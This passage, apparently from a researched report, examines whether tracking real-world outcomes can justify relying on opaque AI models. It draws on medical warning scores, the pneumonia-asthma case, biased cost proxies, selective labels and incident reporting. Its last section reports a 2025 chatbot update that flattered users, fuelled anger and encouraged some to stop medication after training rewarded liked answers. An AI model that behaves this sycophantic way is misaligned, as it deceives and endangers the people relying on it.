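# Can monitoring real-world outcomes stand in for understanding an AI model?

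## What outcome monitoring is and what it is asked to show

Outcome monitoring means judging a model by tracking what happens to people or things after it goes into use. Regulators have long followed medicines this way after approving them, and many now want the same for software that predicts which patients will fall ill. Much of that software is opaque, meaning people can see its inputs and outputs but don't understand how it gets from one to the other. A common response is that a hospital can rely on a model without knowing how it works, as long as somebody tracks the results and they are good. How far this is true depends on what a record of results can establish, and people use the word "monitoring" for several activities that establish quite different things.

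### One score and four kinds of monitoring

Hospitals compute the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) from routine measurements such as pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, and use it to flag patients likely to deteriorate. Two Duke University hospitals in the United States built the score into their electronic records, so that a high score alerted the nursing staff. Bedoya and colleagues compared 42,402 patients from before the change with 42,920 from after. The system produced 175,357 alerts, more than 100 a day for some patients, and nurses ignored 86% of them. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026), a review of such deployments, retells the result.

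The study also compared how often patients died or went to intensive care before and after the change. The hazard ratio, roughly the rate after the change divided by the rate before it, was 0.94 at the academic hospital (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.05) and 0.90 at the community hospital (0.77 to 1.05). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Both intervals include 1, so the study found no clear effect, though the results are also consistent with a modest benefit.

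A hospital with a system like this can monitor it at four points. The easiest place to start is the inputs. Staff can check whether the measurements reaching the model still resemble the ones its developers tested it on, which might change if the hospital buys new bedside monitors or starts admitting older patients. They can do this without waiting for patient outcomes, but it gives only indirect evidence of whether the model still works. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in how the inputs relate to patient outcomes. If doctors adopt a new treatment, the same pulse and blood pressure may lead to a different result, and checking the inputs alone would not reveal the change. The inputs can also change without making the model worse, since it may work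 well for older patients too.

Staff can also watch the model's outputs by counting alerts or plotting scores. Amusa and colleagues list a case from the COVID-19 pandemic in which alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose by 43% and staff temporarily switched the model off. A jump like that is a good reason to look into the model, but it doesn't show whether the alerts had become less accurate or the patients had become sicker.

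Monitoring predictive accuracy means comparing the predictions with what then happened, to see whether the flagged patients deteriorated and the others stayed well. This requires a record of each patient's outcome. Dolin and colleagues point out that such records often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist.

The remaining kind of monitoring measures whether patients fare better or worse with the model in use. Accuracy alone does not show this, because a correct prediction can still change nothing. Duke also used a model that predicted which patients would need to return to hospital. Amusa and colleagues report that staff could do something for only about a quarter of the patients it flagged, because they lacked the resources and a clear course of action.

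"Outcome monitoring" here covers tracking the model's accuracy and tracking how patients fare, since both rely on a record of what happened to people. It does not cover monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, which is useful but which a hospital could do for years without learning whether the model had harmed any patients.

Outcomes sometimes favour the model that is harder to understand. COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, is a neural network, so nobody can check it by hand the way a nurse can check the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which is a sum of points. In a study of 6,217 patients with sepsis at the University of California, San Diego, deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points after COMPOSER was introduced. That is a relative fall of 17%, or about 22 extra survivors in five months. The study compares 705 days before the launch with 145 days after it, so any other improvement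 in sepsis care over that time would look like a benefit of the model.

In this report, understanding a model means knowing how it produces its outputs well enough to predict its behaviour in cases nobody has yet observed. NEWS is easy to understand in this sense, because anyone with the points chart can work out the score for any patient. But Duke could not tell from the chart whether the alerts would help.

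### How to measure a score's accuracy

Five measures are very common in work on clinical scores, and they can be explained with a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients. In this group, 50 patients deteriorate and the score flags 135.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how often the event occurs in the group, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients that the score catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who do deteriorate, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The same table can therefore lead a manager to hear that the score catches four in five deteriorating patients and a nurse to find that about seven in ten alerts are false.

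Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the hospital moves the score to a quieter ward, where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate. If the score still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it produces 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones. The positive predictive value drops to about 7%, although the model has not changed. A figure from one hospital can therefore mislead another, even when nobody has made a mistake.

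Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who deteriorate above patients who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, the 50 patients who deteriorated and the 950 who did not form 47,500 pairs. If patients are ranked only by whether the score flagged them, the patient who deteriorated ranks higher in 34,200 pairs, lower in 950 and equal in 12,350, which gives an AUC of 0.85.

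Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model assigns a 30% risk to each flagged patient and a 1% risk to each of the others, its calibration is good, because those figures are close to what happened. Doubling both numbers would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a doctor who took the figures at face value would think every patient was in twice as much danger as they are. Amusa and colleagues advise hospitals not to rely on discrimination alone, and to give priority to calibration and to whether the score improves decisions.

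All of these are averages, and Dolin and colleagues warn that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. The table would look the same whether the ten patients the score missed had nothing in common or all had dark skin, which could happen if the score relies on a sensor that works less well on dark skin.

The table also doesn't show whether using the score made anyone better off. The standard way to find out is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients or wards to the model or to usual care, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the model. A randomised trial of CONCERN, another early-warning system for hospital wards, reported 35.6% lower mortality. The studies of NEWS and COMPOSER only compared patients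 before and after the systems were introduced.

### Monitoring of medical AI in late 2026

In the United States, most scrutiny of AI medical devices comes before they go on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three had a study of results such as death, illness or readmission. Follow-up after sale is also limited. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The FDA can already order a manufacturer to collect data on a device it sells, as the Paragon Institute's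 *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) notes, and it is now working on broader monitoring. On 3 December ECRI (2026), a nonprofit organisation that works on healthcare safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. The work is at an early stage. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method in November and gave no timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that the manufacturers' trade group, AdvaMed, warned the FDA against "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements.

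General medical-device law in the European Union and the United Kingdom already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, whether or not the products contain AI. The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. In 2026 the EU postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). In the UK, a national commission recommended in September 2026 that regulators and hospitals monitor AI devices throughout their working lives. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and devices, 2026, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*). The system is not yet in place. *UK Government Backs Plan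 for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) gives December 2026 as the target for draft guidance on devices that change after approval, and spring 2027 as the deadline for a plan covering all the recommendations.

### Detecting a decline and certifying safety

Most of these schemes have the fairly modest aim of noticing when a device has become worse. To do this, a hospital needs to know how well the model used to perform and how well it performs now, and to decide how large a drop it will tolerate. In the statistical test that Dolin and colleagues propose, the hospital assumes that performance has not fallen by more than the tolerated amount unless the data count strongly against that assumption.

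This is a sensible way to run an alarm, since staff soon ignore one that goes off every week. But it means that the absence of an alarm may be only weak evidence that the model still works as well as it did. Suppose a score used to catch 80% of deteriorating patients. In the month after a software update, ten patients deteriorate and the score catches seven of them. That shouldn't trigger an alarm, because a score that still catches 80% would catch seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time. Yet a score that now catches only half would still catch seven or more about one time in six. The hospital can't tell from this result whether the model has become worse.

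To certify a model is to give evidence strong enough to justify relying on it for a stated use at a stated level of risk. Certification starts from the opposite assumption, that the model may be too dangerous to use, and the evidence has to rule that out. Seven out of ten falls far short of that. More data would strengthen the statistical evidence, but certification also requires things that a test for decline leaves out. Such a test would not flag a model that has missed half of all deteriorating patients since it was introduced, because its performance has not declined. Certification also has to cover every kind of failure that would make the model unacceptable, whereas an alarm is useful even if it detects only one.

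Incident reports have a similar limit. Cohen (2025) took part in the first systematic assessment of AI devices in the FDA's database of medical device incidents. The assessment covered about 950 devices and found the existing system insufficient for judging whether they are safe and effective. A report can expose a fault that nobody had suspected, but a lack of reports could mean either that a device is safe or that nobody traces its errors back to it.

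The argument for relying on opaque models needs outcome monitoring to certify them. People disagree about whether a hospital should also want an explanation of the model. Even Schabacker told buyers that "There can't be any black boxes", although the disclosure he then described was mainly about whose data went into developing and testing the device. Outcome monitoring can stand in for an explanation only if somebody records harm when it happens, and the harm is frequent enough to show up in the data and appears while there is still time to act. Investigators must also be able to trace the harm to the model and rule out other causes in the hospital. Finally, the record has to hold for new patients and situations.

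## The case for relying on a tested model that nobody understands

Doctors prescribed aspirin to treat pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have treated mood disorders with lithium for over half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients accept these drugs because tests have shown they help, so it can seem inconsistent to reject a well-tested model because nobody can explain how it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London developed this idea into an argument about medical AI.

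### Why testing may deserve more trust than explanation

London begins with engineering. Engineers know what loads a bridge must carry and how its materials behave, so they can work out beforehand whether it will stand. Their explanation is good evidence that the bridge is safe because the theory behind it is nearly complete. Many people expect the same of medicine, and therefore of a medical model.

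Medicine rarely meets that standard, because doctors often know little about what causes a disease, and their theories about treatments have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that it did not. A plausible theory also led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, which harmed them. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing more lung cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

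Drug development gives a rough idea of how often something that should work in theory fails in practice. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there, even though somebody usually had a theory of why each one should work. London concludes that the result of a rigorous test is often more reliable than the theory meant to explain it.

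Doctors' judgement is also opaque. A doctor whose patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials has to guess how far the results apply. The doctor may not be able to say which facts about the patient decided it, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Rejecting an opaque model can therefore mean relying on an opaque human judgement, which is harder to test. If the model would have caught more disease, some patients' health will suffer because it was rejected. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to think it benefits patients in some other way.

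In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue against London but accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful objection to banning opaque models altogether. The comparison has limits. Aspirin relieves pain quickly in many people, and they can feel it working, whereas a model might fail only in a small group of patients or cause harm that takes months to appear. A model's developer can also change it with a software update.

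In the mastectomy example, surgeons could see how their patients fared for as long as they performed the operation, yet the false theory survived. They lacked a comparison with similar women who had the smaller operation, which the trials supplied. London's examples are therefore good evidence for trusting controlled tests over theories, but they give much less support to trusting a record of outcomes without such a comparison.

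### Trust in a reliable process

Philosophers have a more general account of why a person might reasonably trust something without understanding it. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, for example, but they are still justified in believing what they see in good light.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this idea to medical AI. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that doctors are justified in trusting a dose if the system is reliable, even though no human could follow every step of the calculation. They doubt that a second program built to explain the first would solve the problem, since people would then need a reason to trust the explanation.

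The question then is how anyone knows that the system is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma borrow four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data. They can run robustness checks, which help to show whether a result reflects something real or only the way they built the model. They can also look at the history of successful and failed implementations, and ask experts to judge the results. Durán and Jongsma would also count some insight into how the system works. A record of patient outcomes would be part of the evidence under this scheme, but not all of it.

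Reliability also depends on where people use a system. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. People therefore learn little from hearing that a process is reliable unless they also know the patients and the setting.

Doctors can disagree about what to do even when a prediction is reliable. Suppose an algorithm correctly identifies a premature baby as having a raised risk of sepsis. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, and that doctors and patients still have to weigh the options.

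### Asthma and pneumonia

A popular argument against opaque models comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers at several institutions wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

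The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up a weight for each fact about a patient. The researchers still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

They had also trained a system that produced written rules. It was less accurate, but people could read it, and one of its rules said that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

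London attributes this pattern to the neural network, but nobody had observed it there. The researchers found it in the rule system and inferred that the network must have learned it too. Logistic regression had also learned it, but in that model they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

They knew ways to repair a network too, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The researchers decided to use only models they could understand, even if those models were somewhat less accurate.

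A standard accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the patients set aside for testing had received the same care as those in the training data. When an asthmatic in the test group survived thanks to intensive care, the model's prediction of low risk counted as correct.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. Their new model draws a separate curve for each feature, such as age or temperature, then adds up the curves and a few terms for pairs of features. A doctor can see from each curve how that feature changes the predicted risk. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. The last two methods are hard to interpret.

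The asthma pattern turned up again, along with two similar ones that the original project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected, but had not yet confirmed, that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The worry about undiscovered faults therefore seems to have been reasonable.

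### A correct answer to a different question

London replies that a model that ranks asthmatics as low risk is "actuarially correct", because it estimates who will die given the care that hospitals normally provide, and asthmatics did well under that care. A hospital could use the model to find groups who do badly under current practice and might need more treatment.

Deciding whom to send home is a causal question, because it depends on what would happen to a patient without hospital care. We can't learn that from records of treated patients unless the records also describe the treatment in detail. Asthma is the most striking case, but every patient's survival in the data partly reflects the care they received. London proposes working out which decisions a data set can support, testing the model on those decisions and keeping people from using it for others.

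Caruana accepts much of this. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the original model as correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. The two sides therefore agree about what went wrong but disagree about how a hospital should protect itself from such faults.

London is right that a mismatch between the data and the decision caused the trouble. Someone could have suspected it without examining any model, by asking what care the recorded patients had received. Logistic regression is easy to understand, but it still learned the pattern. Reading a model can also mislead people. Caruana and colleagues warn that it is "tempting to interpret" intelligible models "causally". In their own model, the predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, and they could only guess at the reasons, such as changes in health insurance after retirement.

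But the researchers learned which patients were in danger by reading the rule, which a general suspicion about the data would not have let them do. They could foresee what the model would do with asthmatics before it had affected any, which is what this report means by understanding. London's preferred remedy is a trial, but a trial does not replace this step. The project was planning a clinical trial, and the researchers had to decide which model was safe enough to put into it. A trial of the neural network might have revealed the asthma problem, but only by putting asthmatic patients at risk.

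Monitoring outcomes might also have missed the problem. Imagine a hospital that treats 1,000 pneumonia patients a year, 50 of them with asthma. Three of the 50 die with intensive care, and 10 would die without it. If the hospital starts sending the asthmatics home, total deaths rise from perhaps 109 to 116, and chance alone often causes a bigger change from one year to the next. Counting the asthmatics separately would make the rise easier to notice, but someone would need a reason to pick out asthma, and the pneumonia data set had 46 features for each patient.

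London's reply shows that the case does not prove that opaque models are unfit for medicine. But it does not refute the points that good accuracy on past patients can hide a dangerous fault and that people sometimes find such a fault by reading the model.

### When a less accurate model might do more good

Hatherley and colleagues attack a different part of London's argument. They point out that a more accurate model does not automatically make patients healthier, because doctors have to act on its output. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people often reject a program's advice even after watching it perform well. Experts and people who find the program opaque are especially prone to this. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore save more lives than a more accurate one that they ignore. Designers have to take the doctors' preference into account even if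 it is a prejudice.

Some doctors also need accuracy less than London assumes. When Carrie Cai and colleagues asked medical practitioners what they wanted from an AI system, some were happy for it just to point out suspicious areas of an image, which a pathologist would examine anyway. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that such users may care more about why the system picked out an area than about how often it is right.

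This is plausible, but staff can ignore a model even when it's easy to understand. Nurses at Duke ignored most alerts from the National Early Warning Score, which is simple to follow. In San Diego, deaths from sepsis fell after the opaque model COMPOSER came into use. Neither study tested whether understanding a model changes how staff respond to it.

Hatherley and colleagues also doubt that hospitals usually have to choose between accuracy and understanding. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simpler models can often match neural networks on structured data such as medical records. People who understand a model can spot errors in the data and correct them in the next version, which may eventually make the model more accurate. The pneumonia results fit this view. On the data set that Caruana and colleagues reused, the old neural networks had beaten logistic regression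 by about 0.02, and the new readable model beat it by 0.014. If a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, London's argument gives no reason to choose the opaque one.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the link between accuracy and health. London objects to giving up accuracy without evidence that patients benefit in some other way, and better survival with the simpler model would be such evidence. Hatherley and colleagues expect opaque models to bring substantial benefits and reject only a general rule that accuracy comes first. Their point about ignored advice is a reason to measure how patients fare as well as how accurately the model predicts.

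### From trials to monitoring

London sets demanding conditions for using opaque models. Developers should test a model on several data sets from different settings and look for circumstances in which it fails. Before doctors use it, a prospective trial should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Regulators should limit it to the tasks for which it has passed testing, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, and discourage other likely uses. Hospitals should then keep auditing it as medical practice changes.

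A hospital that installs a model and watches what happens has no comparison group, so it may not be able to tell whether patients would have done better without the model. It may also be using the model for decisions that nobody has tested. The arguments about aspirin and mastectomy rest largely on evidence from trials, so they don't automatically apply to passive monitoring.

Few devices seem to meet London's standard. Lunde examined 1,357 devices and found that only 12 had posted trial results. Of the studies that existed, 62% were observational, meaning researchers recorded what happened without assigning patients to the device or to usual care.

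In a September 2025 paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a US health-policy think tank, Kev Coleman and Michael Pencina argue for giving monitoring a larger role. They say that some faults appear only after long use, that the FDA lacks the staff to examine every device thoroughly, and that delaying a useful device also causes deaths. Their voluntary scheme focuses on riskier devices that can give different outputs for the same input. If a device keeps learning after installation, the manufacturer would repeat its original tests after one, three, six and twelve months, and then every year. If the outputs vary because of the device's design, hospitals would track its false alarms and missed cases and pool the results.

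Coleman and Pencina present this as an addition to testing before sale, which they call "still necessary". It would also be poorly suited to the pneumonia problem, because a network that stays fixed and always gives the same output for the same patient would probably get only the hospital's existing safety reporting. Repeating the original tests would not help either, because the asthmatics in the test data had received intensive care.

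Regulators are moving in the same direction. In August the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to monitor devices that use generative AI. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that patients will benefit only if somebody enforces and pays for the monitoring. ECRI's chief executive has urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management.

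None of these authors claims that a good record is enough to certify a model that nobody understands. Anyone who says understanding doesn't matter as long as the results are good is making that stronger claim and needs a separate argument for it.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose a hospital has used an opaque model for a year and its record of outcomes looks good. The hospital wants to conclude that the model is safe enough to rely on. For every kind of harm that would make the model unacceptable, it needs five premises:

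1. The harm is in the record. If patients whom the model classed as low risk die at home, the hospital has to learn of their deaths.
2. The harm is frequent enough to detect. A few extra deaths must stand out from the number that would occur by chance.
3. The harm appears in time. The hospital must be able to see it while it can still protect most of the patients who would otherwise suffer it.
4. Investigators can attribute the harm to the model. They need to separate it from the effects of the illness, the treatment and everything else that changed in the hospital.
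5. The record carries over to new cases. Next year's patients, and any new wards or versions of the model, must be similar enough to those already observed.

If all five are true, the hospital can rely on the model for that use without knowing how it works. If any of them is false, the model may still be safe, but the hospital can't conclude that from the record.

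## When the recorded outcome is not the harm

The first premise is that the harm is in the record. This fails if the hospital tracks the wrong thing, if the model's decision keeps anyone from seeing the outcome, or if nobody reports the harm. In each case the record can look good for years, and more of the same data won't reveal the problem.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

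Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used algorithms. The industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

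The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically picked out patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Cost is a proxy outcome here, a recorded quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. Drug trials often use proxies to avoid waiting years for a result. Cost seemed a reasonable proxy because sicker patients usually need more care and insurers keep good records of what they pay.

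The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 and linked them to insurance claims and medical records. They could then compare patients with the same score on how much their later care cost and how ill they were.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
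| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Anyone monitoring costs would have found the algorithm well calibrated for both groups. But at the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. To measure the effect on who was selected, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

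The gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some patients had trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, and that distrust and doctors' prejudice also contributed. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

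The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The doctors who made the final choices corrected only a little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

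Recorded chronic conditions are also a proxy for health, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. The Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, so the true gap in health may have been larger than the measured one.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

A lender finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. A "label" is the recorded outcome used to train or judge a model.

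Suppose an opaque model decides on 1,000 loan applications. It approves 500, and 490 of those borrowers repay. A repayment rate of 98% looks excellent, but it is compatible with two very different situations:

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 490 | 490 |
| Approved, defaulted | 10 | 10 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 50 | 450 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 450 | 50 |

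In situation A, the model approves 91% of the people who would repay. In situation B, it approves only 52% of them, and nine in ten of the people it turns away would have repaid. The lender's records are identical in both situations because the lender never observes the bottom two rows.

The record can even improve as the model gets worse for applicants. If the lender approves only the 200 safest applicants and 199 of them repay, the default rate falls from 2% to 0.5%. In situation B, the model would now refuse 741 people who would have repaid.

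In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes facing this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to test a model against its loan officers' past decisions. It could look up whether people the officers had approved repaid their loans, even if the model would have refused them, but it had no repayment records for people the officers had refused and the model would have approved. D'Amour points out that the mistakes the company could see mostly cost it money, while the ones it couldn't see mostly hurt applicants.

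A hospital's model may rate a patient's risk of cancer as low. If the doctor therefore orders no scan, a tumour may go unrecorded, and the model's prediction will look correct.

Researchers can sometimes recover part of the missing information. In New York City, judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and state law requires them to consider only whether the person would miss a court date. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines whether an algorithm could choose better, using records of 758,027 defendants. The judges had released 73.6% of them, and nobody could know whether the rest would have come to court.

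Judges see things that the data leave out, so we can't assume that the defendants they jailed would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine that judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and that the tattoo is a strong sign of risk. An analyst who can't see tattoos would look at the young people whom judges released and wrongly conclude that the jailed ones were just as safe.

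The researchers partly solved this problem by comparing judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The researchers started with the people those judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and let the algorithm pick some of them to jail. The next most lenient fifth jailed an extra 6.6% of all defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If the algorithm had jailed the same number of extra defendants, it would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction.

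This method works only for making decisions stricter. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm also released people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to make assumptions about those people. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. In the worst case, where everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, 58% of that gain remained, so the result is fairly convincing despite the missing outcomes.

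But the method needs decision-makers who treat similar cases differently. A lender that lets one model decide every application, with one cut-off, has no lenient loan officer to compare it with. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard statistical corrections often fail too, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. If a lender has always refused people with two past bankruptcies, for example, it has no data on similar borrowers from which to estimate whether they would have repaid. A model later retrained on these records will have the same gap.

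The lender could approve a small random sample of the people its model would refuse and see how many repay. That would cost some money but distinguish situation A from situation B. A similar experiment is much harder to justify when the decision is whether to release a possibly violent defendant or send a sick patient home.

A randomised trial that leaves the decisions to people is often easier to accept. Suppose a lender randomly divides its applications between loan officers who see the model's advice and officers who do not. Both groups of applicants should contain about the same number of people who would repay, so if the officers with advice make 50 more loans that borrowers repay, they must have refused about 50 fewer applicants who would have repaid. As D'Amour explains, such a trial can compare the two ways of deciding but can only give a range for how well the model would do on its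 own. It also can't show how many applicants who would have repaid are still being refused by both groups of officers.

### Harms that nobody reports

Some harms are visible to the people they affect but are recorded only if somebody reports them. The United States collects such reports for vaccines through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose similar systems for AI. They cite myocarditis, a heart inflammation that appeared unusually often in reports about the COVID-19 vaccine. Such reports can alert officials to a harm that nobody was looking for, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

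The number of reports depends on how often people use a product, how often a use causes harm, and what share of those harms people report. Suppose people use a chatbot a million times in a year, one use in 1,000 causes harm, and people report a tenth of the harms. That makes 100 reports. The next year they use it three million times, one use in 2,000 causes harm, and people report a fifth of the harms. The number of reports triples to 300, although each use is half as likely to cause harm.

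In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these factors. Their main example is people in the United States talking to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

Public databases were little use for counting these conversations because they rely on news stories. One had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Another had eight and 77 entries, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

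The researchers therefore built an estimate from other figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to their estimate of how many people in the country used a chatbot. They then multiplied the result by the share of bad replies. Again using OpenAI's figures, they put that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

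| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Someone who tracked only the total would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, but tracking only the rate might hide the increase in people harmed. Mengesha and colleagues have medium confidence in the result and, allowing for rough errors in their figures, give a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell and a 10% probability that both rose. In the remaining cases the trend was too unclear to classify.

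I would put less weight on the falling rate than on the need to estimate it.

The fall comes entirely from OpenAI's ratings of its models' replies to "challenging" conversations. The researchers also applied those ratings to other companies' chatbots. Better replies probably do less harm, but the ratings cover only what the chatbots wrote, and nobody followed the users to find out what happened to them.

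The framework is also better suited to following a trend than to certifying a model. If people report one in 100 harms every year, the reports will show whether harm is rising. But they won't show how much harm there is unless someone knows the reporting rate.

### When users approve of a worse model

Companies that run chatbots can also measure outcomes without relying on news stories, because users can rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Dai and colleagues add that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication.

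OpenAI trains its models by rewarding some answers more than others, and this update added a reward for answers that users had liked. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, but it published no experiment separating their effects.

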